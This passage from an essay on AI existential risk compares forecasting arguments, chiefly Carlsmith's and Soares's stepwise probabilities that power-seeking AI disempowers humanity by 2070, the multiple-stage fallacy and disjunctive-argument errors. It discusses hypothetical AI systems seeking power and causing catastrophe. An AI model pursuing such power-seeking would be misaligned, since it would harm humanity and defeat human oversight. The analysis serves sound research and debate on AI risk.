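Yudkowsky suspects a double standard. He asks whether Ngo demanded advance predictions from Christiano, whose essay arguing for a gradual rise in AI capability explains at length why its theories need not fit the record of human evolution. The complaint is fair, but weakening the case for gradual progress doesn't strengthen the case for sudden takeover.

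In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts* (2022), Ngo asks whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI systems would be able to do before human-level AI. Yudkowsky can't think of anything in particular, and says his model doesn't usually let him know such things.

He had made some looser guesses in the 2021 transcript. He said he would not be surprised by online anime companions that held impressively humanlike conversations, and companies now sell such companions. He also said he expected AI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars, though two months later he changed "expect" to something like a very tentative guess. Companies now sell driverless taxi rides in several US cities, so on a plain reading he was wrong. But he based both guesses largely on what regulators would allow, so neither is much evidence for or against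 expected utility theory.

Ngo predicted that AI systems could do mathematics with "shallow" thinking, as they had with the board game Go. Systems have since reached the gold medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. But Yudkowsky also thought that mathematics needed less depth than science, so the result doesn't clearly favour either of them.

Earlier in the 2022 transcript, Ngo and Yudkowsky had considered whether fairly shallow systems could write scientific papers that reviewers liked. Yudkowsky's model allowed for this because he doesn't trust reviewers much, and he recalled that MIT students had fooled journals with computer-generated nonsense. Ngo found Yudkowsky's view reasonable, but said it made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed.

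Explaining unexpected things is a better sign that a theory is true than simplicity or boldness, because a false theory designed for one purpose will seldom explain them. None of the examples in these conversations shows a risk model explaining something unexpected. A better example would be a new kind of behaviour in current AI systems that Yudkowsky's theory predicted and other researchers thought unlikely.

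### Many things going wrong, or many things going right

Another way to compare the models is to count the separate claims each one depends on. In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, divided the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. Soares gave his own rough probabilities for the steps in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened.

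| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that plan | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Unsafe systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% |
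| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **69%** |

According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% a year later.

Soares objects that people tend to choose moderate probabilities for each step, so a longer list gives a lower answer. If every step gets 50%, three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%. His own estimate was 69% with the longer version of the argument and 77% with a three-step version, where he gave the steps 85%, 95% and 95%. Carlsmith's estimates were consistent, at about 5% for both versions.

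Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the journalist Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and got about 2%. According to the article, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth. It also warns that sceptics will be tempted to list more stages.

The same problem affects the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues. *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on their paper, describes it as centered on a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Someone who gives each premise a 50% probability gets a 25% chance of destruction. If the same person gives each of the four survival stories a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is about 6%.

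There is nothing wrong with multiplying if the probabilities are right. The difficulty is that each step that happens should make us more confident about the next. Suppose a catastrophe takes four steps, and all of them depend on how well governments and companies handle AI. There is a 50% chance that they handle it badly, which gives each step a 90% chance. If they handle it well, each step has a 30% chance. Before we know which is true, every step has a 60% chance, and multiplying four of those gives 13%. The right answer is much higher:

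0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 33%

We would have to use 60%, 75%, 84% and 88% for the four steps to get this figure of about 33% by multiplying, because each step that happens makes it more likely that people are handling AI badly, and so that the next step will happen too. Someone who used 60% for every step would get 36% if they divided the same story into two steps, and under 2% if they divided it into eight.

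Carlsmith replies that some arguments do have many independent parts. His example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thinks we should divide an argument where its parts can fail separately, and if several steps share a cause, we should make that cause a step of its own. This is good advice, but people who disagree about AI will probably also disagree about which steps share a cause.

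The dispute between Harms and the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has made the mistake. The blogger divided the route to catastrophe into five stages and estimated its probability at 2.6%. He said he had allowed for the earlier stages each time. Harms thinks he did not allow for them enough, and also left out other routes, such as people using AI to commit atrocities. The stages' probabilities range from 30% to 90%, but their product is close to the 3.1% that results from giving every stage 50%, which may be a coincidence.

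Pessimists can use the same method. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe is fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he says are not his own estimates, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Harms divides survival over a century into 100 separate years. Even a 99% chance of surviving each year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century.

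Listing alternative routes to catastrophe can also exaggerate the risk. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), for instance, argues that AI systems will have many advantages over people, such as speed, and that any one of several would let them quickly outperform us at science. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that small overestimates add up when the list is long. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 18%. Overestimating each at 8% raises that to about 57%. The routes may also share a cause, and then the later ones add less than they seem to.

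The forecaster Nuño Sempere distrusts this kind of reasoning more generally. In a 2023 essay about his scepticism, he says long chains of argument built from imprecise concepts are unreliable. He also thinks we hear more good arguments for AI risk than against it, because people who find the risk convincing spend much more time looking for arguments. That imbalance is a reason to be suspicious of Soares's 77%, but the complaint about imprecise concepts applies to Carlsmith's 5% too.

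The choice of steps can reverse the ranking, because gradual disempowerment ranks above normal technology only if people are more likely than not to lose control. If we used 5% for that probability, normal technology would rank higher, and if we used 77%, gradual disempowerment would. (Both figures are only for catastrophes by 2070 in which AI systems seek power, so they leave out other ways of losing control.)

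Writing out both chains is a useful check, since the chances of catastrophe and survival have to add up to 100%. Someone who gives 50% to each of three steps toward catastrophe and each of three requirements for survival will get 12.5% for each outcome. At least one of those figures must be far too low, but the check doesn't show which.
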